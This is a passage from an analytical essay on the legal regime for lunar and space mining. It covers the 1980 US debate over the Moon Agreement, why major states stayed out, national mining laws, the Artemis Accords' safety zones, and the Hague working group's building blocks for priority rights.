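Ratiner was more worried about who would control the regime. He expected developing countries to demand an assembly with one vote per country and a smaller council in which the United States would also be outvoted. His evidence was the Law of the Sea Conference, where developing countries had used the idea of common heritage to argue for an international mining authority, limits on production, a share of profits and compulsory transfer of technology. In their written questions, the senators quoted Sri Lanka's ambassador, Christopher Pinto, who had said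 that anyone taking minerals from the seabed would "take away my property". Ratiner told the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation that in four of the UN's languages the word for "heritage" meant property.

The agreement's text gives this objection little support. Article 11 creates no assembly or council, and its ban on ownership by international organisations is hard to reconcile with common property. Owen stressed that the parties would have to negotiate in good faith but would not have to accept the result. A party that disliked the regime could decline to join and keep mining, subject to the agreement's general purposes, and the Senate would have to approve any American membership.

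Owen also offered Intelsat as a different model. In that satellite communications organisation, a country's influence depended on its economic stake. Ratiner did not think anyone could repeat that arrangement. Poor countries had needed satellites, but many of them exported minerals and would not want competition from space. NASA's experts doubted there would be much, since they expected lunar materials to be useful mainly for construction in space.

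Ratiner's remaining argument was political. He thought a government that had accepted the principle would find it embarrassing to walk away from the regime. He said that one could probably count on one hand the times the United States had managed to withdraw from an international organisation it disliked. The United States soon gave him some reason to worry less. It had voted for the 1970 declaration that made the seabed common heritage, but in 1982 it refused the treaty that put the declaration into practice. This does not show that leaving a seabed organisation would have been easy, because the United States had not joined one by then. But the Moon Agreement would have put it in much the same position, committed to a principle and still free to refuse the regime.

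Ratiner argued that no company would put a billion dollars or more into a lunar mine while governments were negotiating new rules for it. The talks might take ten to thirty years, and he thought shareholders could sue the directors for wasting the company's money. The objection is serious even without a legal moratorium, because uncertainty can stop a project that the law allows.

Owen answered that investors faced uncertainty either way. Without the agreement, they would depend on the American reading of the Outer Space Treaty, which other states disputed. With it, they would have better grounds for claiming ownership of extracted materials, an express right under Article 8 to place equipment on the Moon, and a ban on other parties interfering with that equipment. When the State Department asked large aerospace and mining companies for their views, about half of those that had replied thought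 the agreement would inhibit private mining. The other half would accept it if the United States attached declarations drafted by a section of the American Bar Association.

Later experience does not settle this argument. Nobody has yet opened a lunar mine, even though the United States stayed out of the agreement, but cost is enough to explain that. Staying out did not remove the uncertainty either. According to the 2020 order, doubts about the agreement's status were discouraging companies four decades after the United States declined to sign it.

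The complaint about vagueness is better supported. The treaty's American supporters and opponents disagreed about what "equitable sharing" required. Ratiner, reading it in the light of the seabed talks, expected an international tax on profits. Owen told the senators that it did not reduce "the exclusive right of the United States" to decide how to share the benefits of its own mining. Delegations that had spent years asking for a regime on behalf of mankind presumably did not think they had agreed to Owen's reading. The subcommittee's chairman, Adlai Stevenson, suggested that the negotiators had knowingly let each country define the term for itself. Ratiner replied that the American definition was "not worth the paper it's written on" and that the future organisation would define the term.

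The bar association's section and Ratiner proposed different ways to fix the problem. The section wanted the United States to state its interpretation when it ratified. Owen said that such a statement would become part of the treaty relationship with any party that did not contest it within a reasonable time. Ratiner wanted states to agree on a definition in a protocol before anyone ratified. Under his plan, each state would license its own nationals and register their claims with an international office, other states would respect claims that met agreed limits on size and duration, and disputes would go to binding arbitration. The L5 Society was therefore not opposed to international rules as such, though Ratiner admitted under questioning that other countries would not accept his definition in the foreseeable future. Registration and limited claims both reappear in the Hague building blocks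 of 2019.

### The Soviet Union, China and the developing countries

The Soviet Union never signed the Moon Agreement, and the only Warsaw Pact member that did was Romania, which often defied Moscow. This makes it hard to believe Dula's claim that the treaty was part of a deliberate Soviet programme to keep private enterprise out of space.

The Soviet objections were mostly about sovereignty. A Soviet delegate explained during the talks that a basic purpose of the 1971 draft had been to keep a regime for resources out of the treaty. His government held that only states, not mankind, could have rights under international law. Owen observed that Moscow often used the same argument to deny that individuals had human rights against their own governments. In 1976 the Soviet delegation objected to giving any body that guided space activities a "supra-State nature". It also opposed an American proposal,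 described by Fukushima and Akiyama, that states give sixty days' notice of missions to the Moon and other celestial bodies.

The Soviet Union won on most of these points. The final text limits common heritage to the agreement's own provisions, creates no organisation and requires information about a mission only after launch. The Soviet Union still did not join, and neither has Russia. One likely reason is that it had little left to gain. The Outer Space Treaty already kept nuclear weapons and military bases off the Moon, the last Soviet lunar probe had flown in 1976, and with the United States outside the agreement, its duties would have fallen on the Soviet Union alone. This is inferred from the circumstances, because the Soviet statements quoted at the hearings concern the drafting and not the later decision.

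China's reasons are harder still to document. It joined COPUOS in 1980, after the Moon Agreement's text was finished, so it left no negotiating record. It acceded to the Outer Space Treaty in 1983 and to the rescue, liability and registration treaties in 1988, so its decision to stay out of the Moon Agreement appears deliberate. Opposition to the common heritage principle is an unlikely motive, because China supported that principle for the seabed and later joined the law of the sea convention that applies it. It may have seen no reason to accept duties that the other two large space powers had avoided.

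Most developing countries stayed out of the agreement, which is surprising because they had asked for common heritage in the first place. At the hearings, Ratiner thought they might ratify to gain political leverage, and Senator Harrison Schmitt, a former Apollo astronaut, worried that they would ratify alongside the Soviet bloc, but few did. Argentina, whose delegate wrote the first draft, never signed. Neither did Brazil, whose wording helped to break the deadlock, or Egypt, which had backed the Argentine text. India, which had demanded that nobody mine until a regime existed, never ratified.

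The agreement offered these countries very little in the short term. A state without a space programme would gain a share only if another party to the agreement mined, and the likely miners had stayed out. The 1978 compromise had also removed the moratorium and the international authority that many of them wanted most. A country with a growing space programme, such as India, had another reason to wait, because it could expect to mine one day as well as claim a share. These governments have not directly confirmed any of this, but it fits who joined better than the idea that they had turned against the common heritage principle.

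### Which explanation fits the record

Mayer reports that most commentators blame the benefit-sharing clause for the low number of ratifications, especially by the major space powers. The American hearings don't support this explanation very well. Owen thought the clause left the United States free to decide what it shared, and Ratiner could imagine a president telling negotiators to accept sharing up to a fixed limit. Ratiner objected much more to an organisation that could refuse permission to mine.

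Dislike of the common heritage principle also does not fully explain the rejection. The United States itself had introduced the phrase into the negotiations. Russia and China later joined the law of the sea convention, which contains the same principle and a much stronger authority than anything in the Moon Agreement, though states had by then revised the convention's mining rules. Even the L5 Society would have accepted the words "common heritage" with a definition it liked.

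Fear of the future regime explains the American rejection better. Nearly everything Ratiner said was a prediction about what other governments would do with Article 11 at a conference decades away, and the Church-Javits letter and the industry testimony show that the fear spread beyond the society. This fear explains the developing countries' decisions much less well, because they would have been in the majority at that conference.

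The lack of any benefit from joining accounts for more of the record. It fits Frosch's indifference, the Soviet Union's failure to sign a text whose terms it had largely softened, and the developing countries' neglect of a principle they had fought for. Ratiner predicted that hardly any technologically capable states would ratify without the United States. He was largely right, despite exceptions such as the Netherlands and Australia, and each state that stayed out made membership less useful to the others.

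The remoteness of mining does not fully explain the rejection, however, because the major space powers did not warm to the agreement as mining came closer. Five states joined between 2012 and 2018, when companies were beginning to promote asteroid mining, but none was a major space power, and one, Saudi Arabia, later withdrew. The United States became more hostile to the agreement over the same period. As mining stopped looking remote, the capable states seem to have concluded that they would do better under their own licensing laws.

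The evidence can't fully separate these motives. American critics disliked the phrase because of the regime they expected it to produce, so their testimony supports both explanations. Low expected gains also strengthened every other objection, since a government that expects to gain little from a treaty has little reason to accept even a small risk. Determining whether the Soviet Union and China feared the treaty or were indifferent to it would require internal records of their decisions not to join.

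## National mining laws and the Artemis Accords

The United States passed a space mining law in 2015, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and Italy have since brought mining into their own laws. All five acted without waiting for the international regime that the Moon Agreement calls for. Each licenses its own companies, and all but Italy expressly recognise that a licensed company owns what it extracts. The Artemis Accords, which these five states and three others signed in October 2020, add a procedure to keep operators from interfering with one another. By the end of October 2026, 78 countries had signed the Accords, more than four times the number of parties to the Moon Agreement.

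### What the laws grant

The US statute, *Space Resource Commercial Exploration and Utilization* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2023), lets US citizens engaged in commercial recovery, including American companies, "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" any space resource they obtain. Ownership begins only when a company obtains the resource, so the law gives it no claim to ice still in the crater floor. The right is also subject to the country's international obligations, so a court or regulator could find that a particular operation breaches the Outer Space Treaty.

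Luxembourg's law is broader than the American one, which gives rights only to Americans. The first article of the Luxembourg Space Agency's *Law of July 20th 2017* (2017) reads, in full, "Space resources are capable of being owned," without specifying who may own them. A Luxembourg court could presumably rely on it to recognise ownership of ice that a Japanese company had mined and sold to a local buyer. The Space Review's *Luxembourg's law on space resources rests on a contentious relationship* recounts that the government had to amend an earlier draft after the Council of State, which reviews bills, gave a negative opinion.

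Japan's 2021 Act covers water, minerals and other natural resources in space, according to the Library of Congress' *Japan* (2021). A company with a permit owns the resources it mines once it takes possession of them, provided it follows its approved plan.

The Emirati rules are the newest of the four and the most loosely drafted. The UAE's *Cabinet Resolution No. (204) of 2025 Regarding the Space Resources Regulations* (2025), which replaced rules from 2023, gives an operator property rights over resources it has "explored, exploited, or utilized". Read literally, "explored" could include ice that a company had only surveyed. But the next paragraph refers to "extracted" resources, and the whole article is subject to the country's international obligations, so the property rights probably cover only resources that have been extracted.

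Italy's space law came into force on 25 June 2025, according to *The new Italian space law* (2025) by the law firm A&O Shearman. The activities it regulates include the exploration, extraction and use of natural resources, according to another firm, Legance (2026), so an Italian company can apply for permission to mine. But the law does not appear to expressly grant the company ownership of what it mines, so the company would have to rely on ordinary property law.

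### What a company must do to get a licence

Luxembourg's conditions for a mining licence resemble those for opening a bank. The company must have its registered office and central administration in the country, name every shareholder with 10 per cent or more, and show that its managers are experienced and reputable. It must assess the risks of the mission and cover them with its own money, or through an insurer or bank outside its corporate group. The application fee is between €5,000 and €500,000. Ministers must withdraw a licence that the company has not used within 36 months, and anyone who mines without one faces up to five years in prison. The law regulates what happens on the Moon much less closely. It requires operators to respect Luxembourg's international obligations but has no specific rules on contamination or on interference with other missions.

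The Emirati rules require an applicant to show that it has taken measures to prevent debris, harmful contamination and interference with other space activities. When the mission ends, it must report on the condition of the site and any equipment left there. An operator that causes damage without a permit has unlimited liability under the UAE's *Federal Decree by Law No. (46) of 2023* (2023). Enforcement seems to be starting only now. In July 2026 the country's space agency gave everyone in the sector 90 days to obtain the necessary licences, according to Aletihad's *UAE Space Agency announces 90-day grace period for space sector entities* (2026).

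Italy requires government authorisation and insurance, as EUSPIL's *Italy Approves Its First Space Economy Law* explains. In Japan, a company applies for its mining permit together with the permit for its spacecraft. In March 2026 the Japanese government approved a bill to extend the spacecraft law to reusable rockets, servicing in orbit and return from space, according to Suetomi's *Japan Shifts to Next-Generation Space Transportation Regulation*. The bill could matter to a company that wanted to bring material back to Earth, but it covers transport, not ownership.

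The 2015 US law gave American companies a property right in the resources they mine but left licensing for later. It makes mining subject to "authorization and continuing supervision", the phrase in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, but does not name an agency responsible for either. It only required the President to report to Congress within 180 days on what powers the government would need.

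### What the laws leave out

A mining company on Earth normally gets rights to a deposit before it starts digging. None of these laws can give a company rights to a lunar deposit that bind other countries, because the state that issues the licence has no territory on the Moon. The American law promotes a right to work "free from harmful interference", but it provides no way to enforce this right against a foreign operator. A Luxembourg licence can set limits on a mission, but it does not reserve the site for it.

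The UAE comes closest to allocating sites. Its space agency keeps a database of the purpose, location and duration of each activity it authorises, and can use it to determine priority rights "at the national level". The agency could therefore decide which of two Emirati companies may mine a crater first, but its decision would not bind companies from other countries.

The American, Luxembourg and Emirati texts also impose no duty to share revenue with other countries. Luxembourg's fee only covers the cost of processing the application. The closest they come to benefit-sharing is an Emirati provision that the agency should consider the exchange of scientific information with researchers abroad.

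European Union law is unlikely to fill these gaps soon. The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025, but Galizia's *The EU Space Act* describes the proposal as covering safety, resilience and environmental sustainability. On that description, it would leave ownership to national law.

### How the Artemis Accords work

President Trump's executive order of April 2020 told the Secretary of State to seek joint statements and other arrangements with foreign governments in support of space mining. The Accords followed six months later. The first signatories were the five countries with mining laws, along with Australia, Britain and Canada.

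The main legal claim in NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), made in Section 10, is that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. The word "inherently" implies that some extraction might, for example if a state used a mine as a pretext for holding territory. (A later section examines whether the claim is correct.) The signatories also commit to telling the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about their extraction, but not to sharing the proceeds.

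Section 11 sets out the procedure for safety zones. If the ice-mining company were working for NASA and its excavator threw up dust that could damage other machines, the United States would work out the area in which normal operations, or an accident, "could reasonably cause harmful interference". It would notify the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General of the zone, and explain the basis for it to any signatory that asked. Another signatory that wanted to operate inside the zone would be expected to give notice and coordinate first. The United States should change the zone if the work changed and end it when the work stopped.

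The procedure does not let the United States refuse entry. The signatories commit to respecting free access to all areas of celestial bodies, so a safety zone is meant to be an area where operators coordinate before acting. But the state with the mine draws the boundary, and the zone's size need only be reasonable. The zone can account for accidents as well as normal work, and debris can travel far on the Moon because gravity is weak and there is no air to slow it down. If a newcomer could avoid interference only by staying out, coordination would have much the same effect as exclusion. The zone would be temporary, but it could last for decades if the mine stayed productive.

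The Accords are a "political commitment" and create no legal duties of their own. They cannot be registered under Article 102 of the UN Charter, as treaties are. They could still acquire some legal force, because signatories are supposed to refer to them in their cooperation agreements and to use contracts to pass the principles on to companies working for them.

The Accords also apply only to civil space agencies and those acting on their behalf. If the company were mining with private money for a private customer, they would not directly cover it, though its government could write the same principles into the company's licence. *The Artemis Accords and International Space Law* notes that the Accords extend to the Moon, Mars, comets, asteroids and certain orbits and transit routes, but not to other bodies. They would not apply on the moons of Jupiter, for instance.

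### The signatories and the Chinese-Russian lunar station

Membership of the Accords grew quickly in 2026. Botswana became the 68th signatory on 25 June (NASA, 2026). The total had reached 76 by late September (Dooren, 2026, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*), and Vietnam became the 78th signatory a month later (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*).

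China and Russia have stayed outside the Artemis Accords and are recruiting partners for their own project, the International Lunar Research Station. In October it had 16 member countries, including China and Russia, and two international organisations, according to a statement by the Russian space agency Roscosmos reported by RIA Novosti (2026). *How is China exploring space together with the world?* (2026), a Xinhua article carried by Guangming Online in November, put the total at 17 countries and organisations. The two counts agree if the Chinese one excludes China. More than 50 research institutions have also joined.

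The 78 countries in the Accords and the 16 in the station have made different commitments, so comparing the totals doesn't show how much support space mining has. A country that signs the Accords endorses a list of principles, including the one on extraction. A country that joins the station takes part in a construction and research project, for which Russia is to supply a nuclear power plant. The project does not appear to have a published rule on who owns extracted resources. Some countries see no conflict between the two, and Thailand and Senegal have joined both.

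China mostly offers its partners practical benefits. According to Guangming Online, Chang'e-7 is due to carry six foreign instruments, and scientists from six countries, including the United States, have gained access to Chinese lunar samples. In November 2026, a Pakistani astronaut became the first foreigner to board China's space station.

China has also been working on rules through UN bodies. Global Times' *ITU adopts first-ever resolution on spectrum use for lunar exploration* (2026) reported that on 26 November the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that manages radio frequencies, adopted a resolution proposed by China, Russia and Brazil on radio spectrum for lunar exploration. The resolution has no bearing on who may take ice, but China can cite it when it argues that a body open to all states can still agree on rules for the Moon.

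### The argument from practice

The first argument for national licensing is that it encourages investment. Luxembourg presented its law as one under which operators "can be confident about their rights on resources they extract" (Luxembourg Space Agency, *Luxembourg is the first European nation to offer a legal framework*, 2017). The lunar company ispace (2021) said that it would "enthusiastically support" Japan's law. Clear ownership matters because a customer will not pay much in advance for ice that the seller may not own, and a bank will not accept it as security for a loan. A national law can solve part of this problem quickly, since a company selling to NASA may only need American courts to recognise its title.

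Title to extracted ice alone is of limited value to investors, because national law cannot guarantee that the company will still have access to the deposit after spending several years and a great deal of money on a plant.

A second argument is that good rules depend on experience. The Accords' signatories say they intend to "use their experience under the Accords to contribute to multilateral efforts" on both extraction and safety zones. Nobody has run an excavator at the lunar south pole, so a committee could only guess today how far apart two of them should be. NASA's administrator made a similar point at the Senate hearings of 1980. But the experience will belong to a few operators, who will by then have plants and safety zones to protect. This is a reason to treat early arrangements as provisional, as the Accords do by making the zones temporary and committing signatories to adjust their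 use.

The most ambitious argument for national licensing relies on customary law, which forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. In 1969 the International Court of Justice held that the practice of "specially affected" states is particularly important when a new rule forms. Supporters of national licensing can argue that states that go to the Moon are specially affected by rules on lunar mining, and that their conduct should carry more weight than the opinions of states that do not go.

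These states have already tried to create some practice. In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, at prices from $1 to $15,000, largely to set a precedent for trade in space resources. Japan licensed ispace in 2022 to carry out one of these sales, but the company's lander crashed in April 2023. So far the practice consists of laws, licences and contracts, and no sale of extracted material has been completed. The argument also assumes part of what is in dispute, because if no state may own the Moon, every state arguably has an interest in what happens to it, whether or not it can launch a rocket.

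Russia has been the bluntest critic. When news of the planned Accords came out in May 2020, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Roscosmos, compared the plan to the invasion of Iraq by a "coalition of the willing". A year later, as Japan's parliament was passing its law, he also criticised national mining laws (Foust, 2021, *Japan passes space resources law*).

A more careful version of this complaint is that Section 10 of the Accords interprets Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which also binds states that have not signed the Accords. The United States keeps the Accords' original text, and countries that join sign it without negotiating any of it. Under the law of treaties, later practice can settle what a treaty means only if it shows that the parties as a whole agree. A country that cannot mine has no practice of its own to set against that of countries that can, and if it stays silent, others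 may later claim that it accepted their interpretation.

The coalition replies that it is applying existing law. A presentation on the Accords published by UNOOSA, the UN's space office, describes safety zones as a way to implement Article IX and states that extraction "can and will be conducted under the auspices of the Outer Space Treaty". Any state may sign the Accords, which commit signatories to supporting the work of COPUOS. Botswana, Côte d'Ivoire and Vietnam have signed, which weakens the criticism that the Accords are a club of rich countries.

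This reply is fairly convincing for safety zones, which add detail to Article IX's duty to consult. The UN working group's draft has its own clause on safety zones, so the idea is no longer confined to the coalition. The reply is weaker for Section 10, which adopts one answer to a question that the treaty left open. The number of signatures doesn't settle that question either, because signing places little burden on a government. A state can join for access to NASA's programme and still argue at the UN for benefit-sharing.

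### Two licences for one crater

If Luxembourg and the UAE each licensed a company to mine the same crater, each licence would be valid under the law of the state that issued it. Even if the Emirati agency had recorded its licensee as having priority, that would not bind Luxembourg, whose law has no procedure for assigning priority over sites.

Before issuing its licence, the Emirati agency must take into account the UAE's duty to consult any state whose activities may suffer harmful interference. Both countries have also signed the Accords, so if the companies are working for their space agencies, each government should notify the other of its safety zone and coordinate with it. Two governments on good terms would probably agree on a practical arrangement, such as a minimum distance between machines or a route for landings. Their companies could also share a plant or pay one another to move.

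If two companies mining the same ice deposit failed to agree, the law would give them little further help. Each would own whatever it extracted, so the ice would go to whoever dug faster. A company that had spent years surveying the deposit would have no claim against a rival that used its published results to reach the best part first. Both companies would therefore have reason to rush and to publish as little of their data as they could.

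The law covers physical damage more fully than any other part of the dispute. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state is liable for damage that its space objects cause to another state's objects in space, if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. If the two governments cannot settle a claim, either can ask for a claims commission. The commission's decision is binding only if both governments have agreed to be bound, and otherwise it is a recommendation. The convention covers a broken excavator but not the loss of a good site. The International Court of Justice or an arbitrator could hear the wider dispute only with the consent of both states.

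A clash between an American company and a Chinese state mission would be harder to resolve. China has not signed the Accords, so it has made no promise to respect American safety zones, though Article IX would still apply to both countries. The Wolf Amendment, a US law, also bars NASA from working directly with China without special approval. It still allows some contact, and in 2021 the two countries' space agencies exchanged data on their spacecraft around Mars to reduce the risk of a collision. But avoiding a collision was in both sides' interest and required little of either. If a crater had room for only one plant, one side would have to give up the site, and neither the Accords nor the national laws provide a way to decide which side.

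## The Hague working group's building blocks

The Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group, a private group of experts, met in the Netherlands and Luxembourg between 2016 and 2019. It recommended 20 "building blocks" for any future framework on space resources, including the most developed proposal for choosing between two operators that want the same crater. Under this proposal, an operator would get a licence from its own government and could also enter a priority right in an international register. This would give it an exclusive right to search for or recover resources in a given area for a limited time.

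### Who met, and what they set out to write

The group grew out of a round table that The Hague Institute for Global Justice held in December 2014, according to *The Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group*, a progress report by people who ran the group (Masson-Zwaan, Lefeber and colleagues, 2018). The group's chair, René Lefeber, worked at the Dutch foreign ministry. Leiden University provided the secretariat and eventually shared hosting with seven other organisations from Brazil, Indonesia, Japan, Luxembourg, South Africa and the United States. The Dutch government backed the project, and Luxembourg's government was among several public and private funders, according to the Luxembourg Space Agency's *Building blocks of a future space economy*. Luxembourg was writing its own mining law at the time and knew that a national law alone would not be enough.

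The group had 22 members in its first phase, according to Leiden University (2017). By 2019 it had 32 members and more than 90 observers, according to SpaceWatch.Global. The members came from governments, companies, universities, research centres and civil society. Only members took decisions, but observers could speak when the chair invited them. Giuseppe Reibaldi, the group's executive secretary, put the total at about 120 people from 34 countries.

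COPUOS had more than 90 member states in 2019, and well over half of them had no participants in the working group. None of the eight host organisations was from China, Russia or India, although people from those countries could apply to take part. The officials who took part were not negotiating for their governments. The group adopted the blocks by consensus on 12 November 2019, as *Adoption of the Building Blocks for the Development of an International Framework* reports, but consensus among a few dozen individuals and organisations is much easier to reach than consensus among states.

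The group's task was to assess whether the world needed a framework and, if so, to prepare the ground for negotiations. As a private body, it could not adopt a treaty itself. It wrote elements that could go into either a treaty or a non-binding code, so it did not have to choose between the two. The members also thought it was "neither necessary nor feasible" to write comprehensive rules for an industry that did not exist yet.

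Reibaldi considered UN talks too slow for industry, so he wanted governments to pass the blocks as national laws first, without waiting for a treaty. That would work for most of the blocks, such as safety reviews and duties to publish information, but not for the register, which is useful only if other countries recognise its entries.

### What the blocks provide

The final text, reproduced in Luxembourg and the Netherlands' *Building blocks for the development of an international framework* (2024), starts from a principle of "adaptive governance". States should regulate step by step, "at the appropriate time", on the basis of current technology and practice. For example, they might agree now on how to notify one another of trial digs and leave rules on bringing metals to Earth until somebody is close to doing it. *Developing a Global Order for Space Resources* (2021) similarly argues against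 regimes that stay fixed while participants' goals and incentives change. The weakness is that the building blocks do not specify who decides when the time is appropriate. The Moon Agreement likewise does not specify who decides when exploitation is "about to become feasible".

Under Block 8, operators should be able to acquire rights over extracted materials and products made from them, through national laws or agreements between states, and states should be able to recognise the rights that others grant. Extraction must comply with the non-appropriation rule, but the block does not specify what would breach it. Block 6 addresses a gap in the Outer Space Treaty by giving states jurisdiction over products that are made in space and used in mining for which those states are responsible. A processing plant built mostly of lunar soil would therefore come under some country's law.

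Priority rights, in block 7, apply before extraction. After registration, an operator would have a right to search for or recover resources "for a maximum period of time and a maximum area", and other states would recognise that right. The text does not use the word "exclusive", although a right that let rivals dig in the same place would be worth very little. Commenters on an earlier draft asked how priority rights differed from exclusive ones, and the final version does not explain the difference.

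Mahulena Hofmann, a law professor at the University of Luxembourg who took part in the talks, compares the system to that of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). A government that wants a radio frequency for a satellite notifies the ITU and coordinates with governments whose satellites its signal might disturb. Once the ITU has recorded the frequency, later users must not interfere with it. The comparison fits the procedure better than the resource, because mining depletes an ice deposit, whereas a frequency can be used again after the satellite retires.

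A safety zone protects people and machines from interference, whereas a priority right protects access to the deposit. Under block 11, a state could set up a safety zone around an operation, provided it did not impede other operators' free access, but the state could restrict access "for a limited period of time" if it gave public notice and reasons. It is hard to see how a state could restrict access without impeding free access to some extent.

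Reibaldi and Acierno (2020) told COPUOS that the group's technical panel had concluded that safety zones could not have a uniform size, because environments and activities vary too much. The panel instead proposed almost the same test for drawing a zone that the Artemis Accords adopted later that year. This is probably not a coincidence, since Mike Gold, who led the panel's team on safety zones, moved to NASA and helped lead its work on the Accords.

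Blocks 10 and 12 concern harm more broadly, including contamination, debris, and changes to heritage sites and places of scientific interest. States would have to take measures against such harm and monitor for it. If it occurred, they would have to respond and "consider" whether to adjust or stop the mining. The state that had authorised the mine would still decide whether to stop it.

According to Hofmann, benefit-sharing was the most divisive subject. Participants from countries with more planned economies wanted to oblige operators to pay part of their gains into an international fund or institution, while those from more liberal economies wanted contributions to be voluntary. Block 13 requires states to share benefits by promoting other countries' participation, especially that of developing countries, and lists training, information, joint ventures, exchanges of technology and an international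 fund as ways to do so. But the next paragraph rules out "compulsory monetary benefit-sharing", so the fund would depend on voluntary contributions from states and companies.

The building blocks also provide for the register, a separate public database and one or more international bodies to run them. The database would hold advance notices of activities and safety zones, lists of protected sites, and reports on the condition of sites after work ends. Block 19 only encourages states and operators to settle disputes, for example under the rules for space disputes that the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague issued in 2011.

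### What changed after the 2017 draft

The Hague Space Resources Governance Working Group's *Draft Building Blocks for the Development of an International Framework* (2017) contained 19 blocks. The group took comments on it until October 2018 and then revised it.

| Subject | 2017 draft | 2019 text |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for resources | "Unrestricted", alongside priority rights | No general freedom to search; priority rights can cover searching |
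| Harmful interference | Prohibited | States consult if they have reason to expect it |
| Other harm | "Precautionary approach" to avoid it | "Appropriate measures" to avoid and mitigate it |
| Source of rights in extracted materials | Not specified | National laws or agreements between states |
| Overlapping safety zones | No rule | Consultations |
| Disputes | "Amicable resolution" | Adjudication, other procedures or a mixture |
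| International body | Responsible for reviewing and amending the framework | Responsible for reviewing it |

Several of these changes made the text easier for mining companies and their governments to accept. A precautionary approach could have delayed the first mines considerably, because so little is known about polar ice and how digging would affect it. Naming national laws as a source of rights gave the American and Luxembourg statutes a place in the framework. The change on interference returned the text to the duty to consult in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty.

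Removing the "unrestricted" search resolved a contradiction, because a search cannot be open to everyone in an area where one operator has a priority right to search. The benefit-sharing block hardly changed, so the participants had presumably reached their compromise on it by 2017.

### Two operators and one ice deposit

Suppose Luxembourg and the UAE have both accepted a framework based on the blocks, and a company from each wants the same ice. The figures here are invented. The deposit is a square of crater floor, 2 kilometres on each side, and ice makes up 5 per cent of the mass of the top metre of soil. If a cubic metre of soil has a mass of 1.5 tonnes, the deposit holds about 300,000 tonnes of water.

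The Luxembourg company plans to extract 1,000 tonnes a year for 15 years. Its government reviews the plan for safety, as block 11 requires, and applies to register a priority right over the whole square. The company needs only a twentieth of the ice, which it could get from 0.2 square kilometres, but it does not yet know where the digging is easiest. Block 7 would base the area on "the specific circumstances" of the project, without setting a maximum or specifying who decides. States would register the rights and an international body would govern the register, but neither would have a clear power to reduce an excessive application.

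Three months later, the UAE applies for part of the same square. Its company has spent four years surveying the crater with a rover and has published the results, which the Luxembourg company used. Under block 7, the right arises "upon registration", which suggests that the first to register has priority. But under block 4, states are to take particular account of "the contributions of pioneer operators", and the UAE's company, which found the ice, has a good claim to be the pioneer. The blocks have no rule for ranking the two applications and no period for objections.

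Sundahl (2019), in *An International Registry and Registrar for Priority Rights to Extract Resources*, suggests a procedure that would fill part of this gap. The Emirati company would search an online map, find its rival's entry and judge whether both could work there. If it filed anyway, nearby operators would be notified and could object, and an objection would lead to consultations. If the consultations failed, the company could withdraw, or go ahead and risk liability for any damage. Sundahl also mentions an alternative in which the registrar could accept or reject applications, which would require a stronger institution than the building blocks describe.

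Suppose the two governments compromise. Luxembourg's company gets one square kilometre in the middle of the deposit for 15 years. The Emirati company gets a strip of equal area along the eastern edge, half a kilometre wide and 2 kilometres long, for 10 years. The register lists both entries, and each government recognises the other's.

**The blocks set no maximum duration for rights, and no rule on renewing them or on rights that nobody uses.** Sundahl expects the terms to vary widely, with small areas for scarce ice and perhaps a hundred years for an asteroid that seldom comes near Earth. Without a rule on unused rights, a company could register the best ice and leave it untouched to keep rivals out. Luxembourg's law withdraws unused licences, and the ITU cancels a satellite filing if the frequencies are not in use within seven years. A framework based on the blocks would need a similar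 rule.

The Luxembourg company calculates that dust from its excavators could damage machines up to 500 metres away. Its government therefore adds a 500-metre margin on every side of the one-kilometre square, making the safety zone a two-kilometre square. The zone covers the whole deposit, including all of the Emirati strip, although the priority right covers only a quarter of the deposit. If the UAE applies the same margin, its zone will cover half of the Luxembourg company's site. The blocks give no distance, and no outside authority checks the calculation. They also let either state restrict access for a "limited period" without defining it, though two days for a landing would surely qualify and two years probably would not.

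Because the zones overlap, block 11 requires consultations. **It sets no deadline for them.** After six months without a result, the UAE proposes arbitration under the Permanent Court's rules and Luxembourg refuses. Those rules apply only if both sides agree to use them, and block 19 does not oblige either to do so. **Nobody has the authority to order one company to move or stop.**

The two companies are still better off than they would be with national licences alone. Each has a boundary that the other's government recognises, so neither has to race for the ice in its own area, and the Emirati company got something even though it applied second. Dust and access remain in dispute, though engineers may be able to agree on them. But the outcome depended on the two governments' willingness to compromise over the area, which is where the blocks offer the least guidance.

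### The case for the middle position, and its critics

The main argument for the building blocks is that they offer operators something they want in return for accepting rules. Hofmann was struck by how little the interests of operators and states conflicted in the talks, because operators were keen to work in a regulated environment. This is plausible, since investors want secure access to a deposit as well as title to the ice. Hofmann's later presentation, *The Hague Building Blocks*, describes the blocks as a realistic approach that takes operators' interests into account.

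The building blocks would also help countries that cannot mine yet, because a public register would show them who holds rights to which sites and when those rights end. National licensing gives them no such record, and a company may keep working a site for as long as its own government allows.

Support for priority rights extends beyond the countries that sponsored the group. In *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space*, Su (2022), of Wuhan University in China, recommends that a future regime avoid the controversy over ownership and coordinate miners through priority rights, with different rules for different stages of an operation. But in return, he wants miners to have firmer obligations to cooperate and to help other countries build up their capabilities. He would also keep open the possibility of sharing money, though he expects the major space powers to resist.

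The more common criticism is that the blocks are too generous to whoever arrives first. In the example, the two companies could sell 25,000 tonnes of water between them without owing any other country a payment. Their governments would have to promote participation by others, but a few training places might satisfy that duty. The blocks also list pioneer operators alongside developing countries as deserving particular consideration, although most pioneers will come from countries that are already rich or powerful.

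*The Establishment of the Priority Right in Space Resources Activities* argues that common heritage should be the legal basis for priority rights. The choice of basis could matter in practice because other states have more standing to attach conditions, including payment, if an operator holds its right on behalf of humanity as a whole than if the right comes from the operator's own government.

Defenders of the blocks can reply that a compulsory levy would have prevented the group from reaching consensus and might have kept the likely miners out. That argument is politically persuasive. They can also say that the limits on area and time are a concession to latecomers, but this depends on figures that nobody has agreed. A limit of 100 years on a small deposit, for example, would leave very little to share. Adaptive governance makes this worse in one respect, because although states could add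 payments at a later review, the first operators would by then hold registered rights.

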